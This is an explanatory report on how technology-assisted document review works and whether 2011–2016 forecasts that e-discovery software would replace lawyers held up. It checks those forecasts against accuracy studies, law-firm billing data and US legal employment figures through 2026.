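# Predictions that e-discovery software would replace lawyers, checked against what happened

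## Document review in lawsuits and how a jobs forecast is checked

Discovery is the stage before trial when each side in a lawsuit must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute. E-discovery is the work of finding, reviewing and handing over the emails, electronic files and database records that the other side is entitled to see. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, define the term in relation to civil lawsuits, but government investigators make the same kind of demand, for example when they examine a merger. From about 2011, journalists, software vendors and some legal scholars predicted that software would take over much of this work and eliminate many lawyers' jobs.

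The predictions were about document review, which means reading documents to decide which ones a party must hand over and which are privileged, or legally protected from disclosure, as a client's request for legal advice usually is. The other side's requests tend to be broad, and a single request may cover every message related to a company's financial forecasts over several years. American lawyers must certify that their response is complete to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, so they must be diligent, but the response need not be perfect. A court can still punish a party for leaving too much out, and a party that hands over privileged documents may lose that protection.

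Document review was more manageable when records were on paper. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, recalled that a large case once meant hundreds of boxes, and that one hard drive might now hold the same amount of data. Email also put in writing what people used to say by telephone or in the corridor, and left copies in the mailbox of everyone on the thread. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports that Verizon gathered 2.3 million documents from just 83 employees when the US Department of Justice examined its purchase of the telephone company MCI. About 1.6 million remained after duplicates were removed. It took 225 lawyers about four months, working seven days a week, to read them, at a cost of $13.6 million, or $8.50 a document. Verizon handed over 176,440 of them, about one in nine.

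Traditionally, a company's outside law firm assigned the reading to its junior lawyers, called associates, and billed for their hours. Paralegals, who assist lawyers but may not practice law themselves, sorted and indexed the documents and sometimes did a first reading. Before the software spread, the work was already moving to lower-paid lawyers. Contract reviewers, lawyers whom an agency usually supplies by the hour for one case, cost much less than associates. Remus and Levy (2017) note in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* that much of the associates' review work had gone to contract reviewers by the 2008 financial collapse. Some companies also sent documents to lawyers in India and the Philippines.

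*Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the American research organization RAND, provides the main figures on cost. Eight very large companies gave them cost records from 57 lawsuits and investigations. In the typical case, review accounted for 73 percent of what the company spent on producing electronic documents, processing for 19 percent and collection for 8 percent. Outside law firms received about 70 percent of the money. RAND warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample, and the companies chose the cases themselves. The 73 percent is also a share of document production costs only, and any lawsuit has substantial other costs.

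Pace and Zakaras saw little room to make human readers cheaper or faster, which left software as the way to cut review costs. Pay for contract reviewers in the United States had probably fallen as low as it would go. The highest reading speed claimed was about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a trained speed reader gets through a page and a half and understands about half of it.

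### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, called predictive coding in older sources, is software that uses lawyers' decisions on some of the documents to rank or classify the rest. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2018), Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, describe and compare the main variants, including one they developed and advocate.

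In the simplest version, lawyers read a sample of the documents and mark each one as relevant or not. The software fits a statistical model to those decisions, giving weight to words and other features that are more common in the relevant documents. It then uses the model to score every unread document and ranks them from most to least likely to be relevant. The lawyers choose a cutoff, and human readers review the documents above it to confirm that they are relevant and check them for privilege. The lawyers also draw a random sample from the documents below the cutoff to estimate how many relevant documents it missed, and nobody reads the rest.

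Recall and precision measure the result of a review. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

This example uses invented numbers in realistic proportions. A company has collected one million documents, of which 50,000 are relevant, though nobody knows that yet. Lawyers code a random 5,000 and find about 250 relevant ones. The model ranks the other 995,000. The lawyers read the top 75,000 and find 39,750 relevant documents, a precision of 53 percent. With the 250 from the first sample, they now have 40,000. They then draw 2,300 documents at random from the 920,000 below the cutoff and find 25 relevant ones, about 1.1 percent, which implies that some 10,000 relevant documents remain unread. Estimated recall is therefore 40,000 out of 50,000, or 80 percent. Because this estimate relies on a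 random sample with only 25 relevant documents, the true recall could plausibly be between about 73 and 86 percent.

People have read 82,300 documents, or 8 percent of the million. At 50 documents an hour, that takes about 1,650 hours, against 20,000 for reading everything. But Grossman and Cormack point out that lawyers read everything only in the smallest matters, and otherwise first narrow the documents down with search terms, date ranges and lists of employees. If search terms had already reduced the million to 250,000, the software would save about two-thirds of the reading instead of nine-tenths. The saving also depends on the cutoff, because relevant documents become rarer further down the ranking. To find another 5,000, the lawyers might have to read another 75,000.

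Continuous training has no separate training stage. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that starts from only a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document. The software selects the highest-scoring documents, the lawyers code them, and the software refits the model to the new decisions. This cycle repeats until relevant documents become scarce. One simple rule is to stop when the irrelevant documents read so far outnumber the relevant ones by 1,000. A team that had found 40,000 relevant documents when it stopped under this rule would have read 81,000 documents in total. In Grossman and Cormack's simulations on contest data and four real legal matters, continuous training found more of the relevant documents for the same amount of reading than training once on examples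 that people had picked.

With either method, people normally still read the documents the software selects before they go to the other side, and these readers make mistakes. In one Virginia case, the software found an estimated 81 percent of the relevant documents, but the lawyers who read its selection recognized only about 70 percent of the relevant documents in it. Grossman and Cormack estimate that the whole process identified about 57 percent of the relevant documents.

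### The accuracy studies behind the predictions

The oldest of the experiments tested keyword search. In 1985 Blair and Maron, in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, used a database of about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages, from a lawsuit over a San Francisco commuter train that had failed to stop at the end of the line. Skilled paralegals searched for documents on 51 requests until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20 percent. Roitblat and colleagues attribute the failure to vocabulary, because the railway's side wrote of an "unfortunate incident" where the victims' side wrote of an accident or a disaster. The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that broader searches would have found more relevant documents, but also more irrelevant ones. The experiment tested only searching,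 so lawyers who read every page could still regard their own method as the gold standard.

Roitblat and colleagues tested that method using Verizon's 225-lawyer review. Two teams of five experienced reviewers re-read a random 5,000 of the documents without seeing the original decisions, and two commercial systems classified all 1.8 million usable documents. The software matched the original lawyers' decisions on 83 and 84 percent of documents, while the human teams matched them on 76 and 72 percent. Raw agreement is a generous measure here because the original lawyers had marked fewer than one document in ten as relevant, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 90 percent of the time. The software also did at least as well as the human teams on measures that correct for chance.

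The study's weakness is that it measured accuracy against the original lawyers' decisions, which were no more reliable than anyone else's. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) re-scored the two human teams against a different standard, in which a senior Verizon lawyer had settled the teams' disagreements. The teams' recall rose from around 50 percent to around 80, and their precision from about 19 percent to 58. Both changes are far larger than the gap between people and software. The senior lawyer, Patrick Oot, was one of the original study's three authors, and one of the two software systems had drawn on his rulings.

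For their own comparison, Grossman and Cormack used the 2009 round of the Text Retrieval Conference, a search technology contest sponsored by the US government. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that matched mock legal requests. For each request, either law students or professional reviewers marked a sample of about 7,000 documents as relevant or not. Teams could appeal those decisions to a senior lawyer. The decisions after appeals gave a common standard for scoring both the teams and the reviewers.

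| Documents and reviewers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, first human team | 49% | 20% |
| Verizon, second human team | 54% | 18% |
| Verizon, first software system | 46% | 27% |
| Verizon, second software system | 53% | 29% |
| Enron, human reviewers, average of five requests | 59% | 32% |
| Enron, software-assisted teams, same five requests | 77% | 85% |

The Verizon rows are scored against the original review, which is taken as correct, and the Enron rows against the contest's standard, so the two sets can't be compared. On the Enron documents, the difference in precision is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall is not statistically significant. The people on the software-assisted teams read 1.9 percent of the collection on average.

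These results come from two of the eleven teams. Grossman and Cormack picked the two that they thought most likely to show software beating people, and Cormack had led one of them. They tightened their significance test to allow for the choice, but that doesn't make the best entrants typical. Of the 24 reviews in that year's contest, 15 scored 43 percent or less on F1, a combined measure of recall and precision (their harmonic mean), while the five in the comparison averaged 80 percent. The study supports the claim that some methods beat ordinary review when experts use them, but it is weak evidence about whatever a law firm might buy under the same label.

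Researchers disagree about why the human reviewers missed so much. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed and judged 65 percent of them plain mistakes, 31 percent misreadings of the instructions and only 4 percent debatable. William Webber and two colleagues concluded that relevance is partly a matter of opinion, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a lawyer's commentary on the contest. RAND attributed the problem to human error and cited a case in which seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions judged the same documents. One team found 23 percent of the document groups relevant, and another found 54 percent. The dispute hardly matters for the job forecasts, because the software had a low standard to meet either way.

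A later test compared the software with a better human reader, a Virginia state archivist who had classified about 400,000 emails from a governor's administration. Grossman and Cormack report that the archivist's recall ranged from 89 to 97 percent across three tasks, and the software's from 90 to 96 percent. The software's precision was still modestly higher.

None of these studies measured labor across a whole case or across the market for legal work. The Enron comparison counted documents read. Cormack's team spent about 118 hours on its four requests, and the other team, from the company H5, declined to give its hours. Nobody in the experiment had to collect the data from employees, argue with an opponent about the method or use the documents to prepare witnesses. RAND wanted review costs to fall by three-quarters. It could cite only one study in which software would have saved about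 80 percent of lawyers' review hours, and none of the eight companies it studied was using predictive coding for review.

Software that greatly reduces the cost of document review reduces the client's total bill by a much smaller percentage. Roitblat and colleagues put discovery at up to a quarter of the cost of litigation. If review makes up 73 percent of that, and software removes three-quarters of the review, the lawsuit becomes about one-seventh cheaper. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples, and most lawsuits would save less because a quarter is a high-end figure for discovery's share.

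### From a prediction to a test

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, meaning a measurable outcome and a date for judging it. Predictions about legal software often lacked one. ABA Journal's *A New View of Review*, an early article on predictive coding, quotes Craig Carpenter, a marketing executive at the software maker Recommind, as telling offshore contract reviewers "you will lose your job." His prediction names a group but gives no date or number, and American employment statistics do not cover lawyers in Manila or Bangalore. Anyone scoring it must add a date and a number, for instance that offshore review jobs would fall by half within five years, and should disclose that choice, because a different one could reverse the verdict.

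The outcome also has to fit the claim. Displacement is a fall in the human labor used for a task because a machine does it, and it need not mean fewer jobs in the occupation. Three fractions connect the two. The task share is the fraction of the occupation's hours that goes on the task, the time saved is the fraction of those hours that the technology removes when people use it, and adoption is the fraction of the relevant work on which they do use it. Suppose review takes 10 percent of lawyers' hours, software removes 80 percent of that time, and lawyers use it on half of the work. Their total hours then fall by

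0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.04,

or 4 percent. Against this stands the demand response, the change in the amount of work clients buy when it becomes cheaper or faster. If they buy a little over 4 percent more legal work of all kinds, total hours are back where they started, even though software has taken over a large part of the reading.

Four American sources could show such changes, but each leaves people out. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, asks employers how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. It separates lawyers from paralegals and should catch contract reviewers on an agency's payroll, but it omits the self-employed, including solo lawyers and the partners of unincorporated firms. It also pools three years of answers, so sudden changes show up late. The Current Population Survey (CPS) interviews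 about 60,000 households a month and includes the self-employed. However, it classifies people by their main job, and it reaches so few lawyers and paralegals that the yearly figures are erratic. The Bureau's Current Employment Statistics program produces monthly payroll counts quickly from a large sample of employers, but it sorts jobs by industry rather than occupation. Its figure for legal services includes law firms' receptionists but omits lawyers inside other companies and contract reviewers on staffing agencies' payrolls.

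Of the four, only law firm invoices show which tasks lawyers spent their time on. Remus and Levy obtained invoices for 2012 to early 2015 from a company that analyzes legal bills for corporate clients. The invoices for 2014 totaled $2.31 billion. The data leave out solo practitioners, who are about 40 percent of practicing lawyers, and contract reviewers, whose work is closest to what the software does. The data also depend on how lawyers label their time. One interviewee told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for legal research, so billing lawyers may enter those hours under another heading. Because the company's customers changed from year to year, Remus and Levy could not use the data to trace a trend.

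Even accurate counts of lawyers before and after a technology arrives show little about its effect without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If the number of lawyers grew by 5 percent over a period in which it would otherwise have grown by 9, the software reduced employment even though the total rose. People can just as easily blame software for job losses it didn't cause. Junior positions at law firms became scarcer in the years around the first forecasts, but Remus and Levy think the likely cause was a weak market for lawyers, which the 2008 collapse made worse.

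Nobody can observe how many lawyers would have had work without the software, so anyone checking the forecast has to estimate it. One way is to extend the trend from before the software, which works badly when a recession interrupts the period. Another is to compare lawyers with a similar profession that had no such software, if there is one. A third is to compare firms that bought the software early with firms that bought it late, though the early buyers probably had the most documents to read. The growing volume of documents complicates all three methods. If the number of documents doubles while software halves the reading needed per document, the number of reviewers stays the same. Whether the software displaced anyone then depends on whether clients would otherwise have paid people to read the additional documents. Some would have settled the case instead of paying $8.50 a document.

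## The 2011 forecast that one lawyer would replace 500

The best-known prediction about e-discovery comes from *Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software*, an article by the technology reporter John Markoff in the New York Times on March 4, 2011. Markoff began by comparing the cost of two document reviews. In 1978, five television studios drawn into a US Justice Department antitrust suit against the broadcaster CBS spent more than $2.2 million to examine six million documents, much of it on lawyers and paralegals who worked for months. In January 2011, Blackstone Discovery, a California company, helped analyze 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

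The cost per document was about 37 cents in 1978 and less than 7 cents in 2011. Adjusting for inflation makes the difference larger. Recht (2011), in *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost*, put the 1978 bill at $7.4 million in 2011 dollars, or $1.23 a document, more than 18 times the later price.

The 1978 and 2011 prices probably covered different work. Verizon's full review cost $8.50 a document, about seven times the 1978 price adjusted for inflation. Reading six million documents at 50 an hour would take 120,000 hours, so $2.2 million would have paid only $18 an hour. Markoff described the studios' hourly rates as high, so their teams probably left many documents unread. The 2011 price may also leave out the cost of the lawyers who read what the software selected, since Markoff wrote only that Blackstone "helped analyze" the documents.

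Several of Markoff's other examples came from companies that sold the software. In a passage that e-Court reprinted, he wrote that software from the company Clearwell let one lawyer do work that might once have required hundreds. A law firm using it needed one more day to identify 3,070 relevant documents. Bill Herr, who did not sell software, had organized reviews for a large chemical company, filling auditoriums with lawyers who read documents for weeks. He told Markoff that many such people were "no longer able to be billed out."

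Mike Lynch, the founder of the British software company Autonomy, estimated that after the shift from manual discovery to e-discovery, one lawyer would be enough for work that once required 500, Markoff reported. The newest software, which could detect duplicates and group documents by topic, might halve the number of lawyers needed again. Lynch also predicted that the legal sector "will likely employ fewer, not more, people" in the United States. He gave no date for either forecast and no figure for the second. Markoff cautioned that the effect on employment was difficult to quantify.

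Lynch had a financial interest in both forecasts. Legal IT Insider's *On the Sofa with Mike Lynch, founder of Invoke Capital* lists Autonomy's purchases, including the email archiving and litigation support company Zantaz for $375 million and the e-discovery provider Iron Mountain Digital for $380 million. HP later bought Autonomy for $11.7 billion. Autonomy stood to gain if clients believed that software could replace reviewers. Lynch could still have been right, but his estimate of 500 needs support from someone who wasn't selling the software.

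### One task and a whole sector

Lynch's two forecasts need different tests. The 500-to-1 estimate is about the labor in one task, so the relevant evidence is how many hours people spend reviewing a given set of documents with the software and without it. The sector forecast is about how many people work in law for any purpose. Either could come true without the other. Suppose Lynch was right about review, every case in the country used the software, and review had previously taken 10 percent of lawyers' hours. The fall in their total hours would be

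0.10 × 0.998 × 1.00 = 0.0998,

or about 10 percent, and the sector could still grow if clients bought more of everything else. The sector could also shrink in a recession without anyone using the software.

No published experiment comes near 500 to 1. On the Enron emails, the two teams that Grossman and Cormack selected read 1.9 percent of the collection, or about one document in 53. In the only study of lawyers' hours that RAND could cite, the saving was about 80 percent, or 5 to 1. Verizon's case shows why 500 to 1 is so hard to reach. One five-hundredth of its 1.6 million documents is 3,200, but Verizon handed over 176,440. Even if software had picked out exactly those documents, Verizon would have needed about 25 of the 225 lawyers to read each one once before it went to the government. To reach 500 to 1, Verizon would have had to hand over more than 98 percent of them unread.

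Lynch may have been comparing software with a different starting point, paper discovery, in which people had to fetch, copy and number documents as well as read them. Software saves far more labor compared with that than with a search of electronic files. But large cases had been electronic for years by 2011, so much of the saving from giving up paper had already happened and could not reduce employment further.

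### Predictions with more argument behind them

Markoff's article immediately convinced some practitioners. Sharon Nelson, a lawyer who ran a technology company, asked whether software would replace armies of review lawyers and answered, "In a nutshell, yes." In *Armies of Document Review Lawyers to be Replaced by Software?* (2011), she expected the change to come faster than people imagined because clients would press their law firms for the savings. A few years later, Remus and Levy described Markoff's warning as common wisdom.

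The linguist Mark Liberman disagreed the day the article appeared. His Language Log post *Legal automation* (2011) blamed the shortage of jobs for young lawyers mainly on the recession, and then on law schools that had recruited too many students. He allowed that the market might get worse if the computer scientist Tom Mitchell was right. Mitchell had told Markoff that within ten years computers would understand "quite a bit about language," which turned out to be a good forecast of the technology. But Liberman also saw that better software could instead make lawyers so cost-effective that the number of lawsuits rose.

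The British writer Richard Susskind made a broader case than Lynch's in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008) and *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013). He argued that a lawsuit or a business deal can be split into separate tasks, and that clients who want lower bills will send each task to whoever does it most cheaply. For document review, that might be a contractor in India or a program. In the 2013 book he predicted that lawyers and legal institutions would change more in the next two decades, to about 2033, than they had in the past two centuries, but he didn't say how to measure the change. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), he and the economist Daniel Susskind argued that technology at first makes traditional professionals more efficient and only later displaces much of their work. Rising employment in the 2010s and 2020s is compatible with this view, so it is weak evidence against the Susskinds.

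John McGinnis and Russell Pearce, two American law professors, were more specific about who would lose. *The Great Disruption* (2014) lists five areas that machines would transform: discovery, legal research, the drafting of forms, the drafting of briefs, and the prediction of case outcomes. McGinnis and Pearce expected the most talented lawyers to gain, because machines would help them serve more clients. They thought courtroom advocates and specialists in fast-changing fields would be fairly safe, but ordinary lawyers doing routine work would lose business as prices fell. A widening gap in lawyers' pay and lower prices for routine services would support most of these predictions, whether the number of lawyers rose or fell.

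Two British forecasts give numbers and dates, which will make them much easier to check than Lynch's. According to Legal Business' *Robot law*, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2016 that automation would cut the country's legal jobs by 39 percent over two decades, or by about 2036. Irish Legal News' *Legal sector could shed tens of thousands of jobs with AI take-up* reports a Law Society estimate that 4 percent fewer people would work in the profession by 2027. Researchers commissioned by the English legal regulator thought that faster adoption of technology could cut another 7 percent.

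A skeptical 2014 article quoted in *Four Futures of Legal Automation* traced such predictions back to the invention of the typewriter and noted that lawyers had prospered through word processing, email and computerized legal research. *Automating the Professions*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that even Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who calculated in 2013 that nearly half of American jobs were at risk of automation, put the risk for lawyers below 4 percent.

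### Employment in law since 2007

Lynch's forecast for the legal sector can be checked, but doing so requires choosing a starting date and a data series. The simplest reading is that fewer people would work in legal services than in 2011.

Legal services employment has risen instead of falling. FindLaw (2026) lists 1.2452 million jobs in July 2026, up 1.8 percent in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lists 1.2512 million in October, up 1.9 percent in a year, while total US payroll employment grew by only 0.6 percent. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* calls the October figure a record, so it is also higher than in any month before the 2008 recession.

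Legal employment grew slowly at first. The legal sector had 1,127,600 jobs in November 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Sector Adds 600 Jobs in November*. In November 2018 it had 1,135,700, which was 100 fewer than a year earlier, according to ABA Journal's *With November losses, legal services industry has 100 fewer jobs* (2018). By November 2023 it had 1,186,700, as ABA Journal's *Legal sector adds 8,400 jobs over 3-month period* (2023) reported. Legal payrolls grew by 11 percent from November 2015 to October 2026, about the same as total employment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 142.8 million jobs at the start of that period.

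Revisions make these comparisons less precise. In early January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Legal Services* showed 1,205,800 jobs for October 2025. The Bureau later raised that figure by 1.9 percent, to 1,228,400, which is as much as the growth over the whole following year.

Payroll counts also omit self-employed lawyers who haven't incorporated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly index, *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, includes them and covers the legal industry from 1987 to 2025. Whether the sector grew or shrank by this index depends on the start year.

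| Start year | Change in legal industry employment by 2015 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +1.1% | +6.2% |
| 2006 | −8.5% | −3.9% |
| 2007 | −6.2% | −1.5% |
| 2010 | −1.5% | +3.4% |
| 2011 | −2.9% | +1.9% |

Employment in the industry peaked in 2006, fell by 7 percent over the next four years and then recovered slowly. Lynch's forecast was correct if judged by the figures for 2015, 2020 or 2022. In eight of the fourteen years after 2011, the industry employed fewer people than it had in 2011. But Lynch spoke early that year, so 2010 is just as reasonable a baseline, and employment was below its 2010 level in only three of the fifteen years that followed.

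Employment in the legal industry has lagged behind the rest of the economy since both 2007 and 2011. Total payroll employment was 131.5 million in August 2011, according to *Employees on nonfarm payrolls by industry sector and selected industry detail* (2012), and 158.4 million in October 2025. It rose by 20 percent over that period, while legal industry employment rose by 1.9 percent. Since 2007, private employees' total weekly hours have risen by 16 percent, while the number of people working in the legal industry has fallen slightly.

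The payroll series shows growth of 9 percent from 2015 to late 2025, compared with 5 percent in the index. Some of the difference may come from revisions, but a decline in the number of self-employed lawyers would have the same effect. If the industry grew as fast in 2026 as its payrolls did, the index will return to about its 2007 level, still 2 percent below 2006.

The number of lawyers grew much faster than employment in the legal industry. The Bureau's occupational survey, which omits the self-employed, counted about 556,000 lawyers in May 2007, 571,000 in May 2011 and 731,000 in May 2023. The 28 percent increase from 2011 to 2023 exceeds the growth in total employment from 2011 to 2026. The Bureau cautions against using this survey to trace changes over time, but a change in method is unlikely to account for 160,000 additional lawyers. The number of lawyers probably rose this much in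 a nearly stagnant industry because firms employed fewer secretaries and other support staff, and because more lawyers worked for other companies and in government.

Lynch was very wrong about lawyers but only slightly wrong about the sector, where the figures could have supported his forecast for many years before it proved wrong.

### Bessen's argument that cheaper discovery created work

The economist James Bessen made the best-known case against the forecasts in *The Automation Paradox*, which The Atlantic published in January 2016. Bessen wrote that e-discovery software had become a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s, yet employment in law had "grown robustly." Census Bureau data showed 250,000 more lawyers than in 2000. Paralegal and legal support jobs had also increased by more than 50,000.

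Bessen's explanation was that demand grew because software made it cheaper and faster to search legal documents. Law firms searched more of them, and judges allowed broader discovery requests. He compared this with cash machines, which took over part of bank tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers rose.

Bessen (2016) argues in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that completely automating an occupation eliminates its jobs, but partial automation need not, because the remaining human work becomes more productive and its product cheaper. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers rose because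 people bought so much more cloth. Bessen notes that employment falls if lower prices do little to increase demand. One occupation can also take work from another, as graphic designers with computers did from typesetters.

If software removes 80 percent of the time spent on each document, clients must have five times as many documents reviewed before total review hours return to their original level. At Lynch's ratio, they would need 500 times as many. A fivefold increase is easy to believe, given how quickly the volume of email grew. But Bessen's article has no figures on how many documents law firms searched, or on how much more discovery judges allowed.

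Demand for discovery also differs from demand for cloth. In American lawsuits each side normally pays for its own search, so the party that asks for documents doesn't pay for the review. A lower price affects the request mainly through the judge, who can refuse demands that cost too much for what is at stake. The argument therefore depends most on Bessen's claim about judges, which could be tested by comparing rulings on similar requests over time. Cheaper review might also lead to more lawsuits, as Liberman suggested, but it lowers the price of a whole lawsuit only modestly. If a lawsuit becomes one-seventh cheaper, as in the rough calculation from RAND's and Roitblat's figures, there would have to be about one-sixth more lawsuits to keep clients' total spending level.

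Bessen's job figures also start in 2000, which makes them poor evidence about what happened after 2011. On the Bureau's index, the legal industry grew by 10.5 percent from 2000 to 2006 and then lost most of that gain by 2015. The growth came while law firms were adopting databases and keyword search. It had stopped before the software in Markoff's article was in general use, and as late as 2012 none of RAND's eight companies used predictive coding for review. The decline in the legal industry doesn't refute Bessen's numbers, because he counted people in legal occupations wherever they worked.

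By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Your next lawyer could be a machine* (2017) quotes the legal news site Above the Law, which wrote in 2016 that the number of legal jobs had declined. Above the Law attributed the decline to a combination of the 2008 recession, globalization, larger law school classes and new technology. Official figures could support either Bessen or Above the Law, depending on whether the comparison starts in 2000 or 2006.

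The main gap in Bessen's argument is that he had no comparison group of similar workers who lacked the software. The recession cut companies' spending on lawyers at about the time the software arrived. Law school enrollment rose until 2010 and then fell steeply, which changed the number of new lawyers about three years later, regardless of how firms reviewed documents. The amount of litigation, regulation and deal-making also changed. Each of these changes could have hidden job losses caused by software or been mistaken for them.

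Bessen's working paper compares all American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Those that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7 percent a year at the average level of use. Some of that growth came from taking work from other occupations in the same industry, so the net association between computer use and growth was 0.45 percent a year. This is evidence that computers don't generally destroy jobs. It is weak evidence about e-discovery, because lawyers use computers for nearly everything and because growing occupations may be the ones that can afford more computers. The paper mentions e-discovery only in a footnote, as an example.

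Finding a suitable comparison group for lawyers is hard. Accountants, engineers and management consultants have similar education and clients, but each profession has had its own software and business cycle. In the Bureau's figures for the year to October 2026, employment was flat in accounting and bookkeeping firms, grew by 1.9 percent in legal services, and grew by 2.9 percent in architecture and engineering firms. Whether something appears to have helped or held back legal employment therefore depends on which profession is used for comparison.

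### Whether jobs would have grown faster without the software

Defenders of the 2011 forecasts can argue that legal employment would have grown faster without the software. ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?* quotes Remus and Levy, who doubted the more dramatic predictions but still thought that automation was having "a significant impact on the labor market for lawyers." Markoff himself later reported Levy's more cautious finding, summarized by MIT News, that even the most advanced AI would make "only modest inroads" into the profession for the time being.

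The shortfall that the defenders' argument depends on does exist. From 1987 to 2007 the Bureau's index for the legal industry rose by an average of 1.1 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about 128 in 2025, but it stood at 103.5, some 19 percent lower. Software could be responsible for part of that gap.

Software can hardly explain most of the 19 percent gap. The industry stopped growing after 2006, and most of its decline came by 2010, before Markoff's article and before many clients used software to classify documents. In the earlier illustration, lawyers used the software on half of all review, and hours fell by 4 percent, about a fifth of the gap. The inputs would have to be very different to explain all of it.

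These series also can't reliably show an effect as small as 4 percent or so. Moving the start year from 2006 to 2011 changes the result by almost 6 percentage points, and one revision of a monthly payroll figure changed it by nearly 2. The defenders' reply may therefore be true, but it is a weaker claim than Lynch's. He forecast that the sector would employ fewer people, and slower growth still means it employs more.

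## The 2016 estimate that automation would cut lawyers' hours by 13 percent

Employment counts are too imprecise to show an effect of a few percent, so an estimate of the software's effect has to start from how lawyers spend their time. Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, used lawyers' bills. They calculated that if large law firms adopted all the relevant software at once, their lawyers would need about 13 percent fewer hours to do the same work. Spread over five years, the reduction came to 2.5 percent a year. The legal research blog beSpacific lists a first draft of their paper dated December 30, 2015, and the published version followed in 2017.

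Other writers had argued that software was displacing junior lawyers, but had not asked how much time those lawyers had been spending on document review. Remus and Levy wrote that without such data, predictions about employment were "mere speculation."

### What large firms billed for

The invoices came from Sky Analytics, a Massachusetts company. Each invoice typically covers a short stretch of work under one of 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy combined into 13 tasks. They also knew the firm's size, whether the lawyer was a partner or an associate, and how long the lawyer had practiced. Their estimate uses invoices from firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

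The invoices leave out solo lawyers, contract reviewers, and time that firms don't charge to anyone, such as the hours partners spend looking for clients. Firms also bill for only part of their junior associates' hours. Sky Analytics saw only the bills sent to its own customers, so it could not supply a complete set from any one firm.

Document review, the task that Markoff's article was about, took 4.1 percent of the hours that the largest firms billed. Associates in their first two years spent 8.5 percent of their billed time on it, other associates 4.5 percent and partners 1.1 percent. Legal analysis and strategy took the most time, 28.5 percent, followed by court appearances and preparation at 13.9 percent and legal writing at 11.4 percent.

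Some of these shares are hard to believe. Legal research was recorded as 0.5 percent of hours, or three minutes in a ten-hour day, probably because lawyers billed research under headings that clients object to less. If so, the figure for document review may be wrong too. Fact investigation took 9.2 percent of hours, and some of that may have been document review. If three of those 9.2 points were, the estimated saving would rise by 2.4 points, to about 16 percent.

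### How the estimate adds up to 13 percent

Remus and Levy sorted the 13 tasks into three groups by how much of the work software could do, and put only document review in the group where software could do the most. They based the sorting on 18 months of interviews with computer scientists, software developers and practicing lawyers, and called the results "eyeball" classifications. They thought software could take over work that follows a pattern, even one that the people doing the work can't put into words, but could not handle open-ended conversation or situations very different from its training data.

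| Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Reduction in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 points |
| Legal analysis and strategy, case administration, drafting of documents, due diligence, legal research | 39.0% | 19% | 7.4 points |
| Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, other communication, negotiation, document management | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 points |
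| Total | 99.1% | | 13.7 points |

The total is the sum of three products:

(0.041 × 0.85) + (0.390 × 0.19) + (0.560 × 0.05) = 0.137.

Remus and Levy give the result as 13 percent. The same method gives 13.5 percent for the smaller firms in the data.

None of the three savings rates comes from measurements in a law firm. Remus and Levy assumed 85 percent for document review to avoid underestimating the effect. They took the 19 percent from a large bank, where one department handled problem checks, such as those written on closed accounts. Employees there had searched through boxes of paper to find a particular check. After the bank switched to digital images and reorganized the department, 470 people could do the work that had needed 650, a reduction of 28 percent. Remus and Levy credited two-thirds of that reduction to the images, which gives 19 percent.

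The 5 percent comes from a study of 42 medical practices that were adopting electronic records. Where doctors used the records one standard deviation more, they were 5 percent more productive. They saw more patients a day, partly because the records made it easier to delegate work to physicians' assistants.

The bank study affects the result most, because Remus and Levy applied its 19 percent saving to legal analysis and strategy. That task contributes 5.4 points to the total, more than document review does. Time saved searching through boxes of checks is weak evidence of how much faster lawyers can decide how to argue a case. The choice is a little more reasonable if the category contains a lot of relabeled legal research, which software does speed up. With a 5 percent saving on legal analysis, the total would fall from 13.7 to 9.7 percent. Remus and Levy may also have underestimated the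 saving on legal writing. They put it in the lowest group because no software could then work out how precedents apply to new facts, but language models have since made that judgment out of date.

Document review accounts for 3.5 of the 13 percentage points, or about a quarter. Spread over five years, that is 0.7 percent of lawyers' hours a year, and a single revision to the payroll figures can be larger than that. The software could have removed 85 percent of the review hours in these firms without a recognizable effect on employment data.

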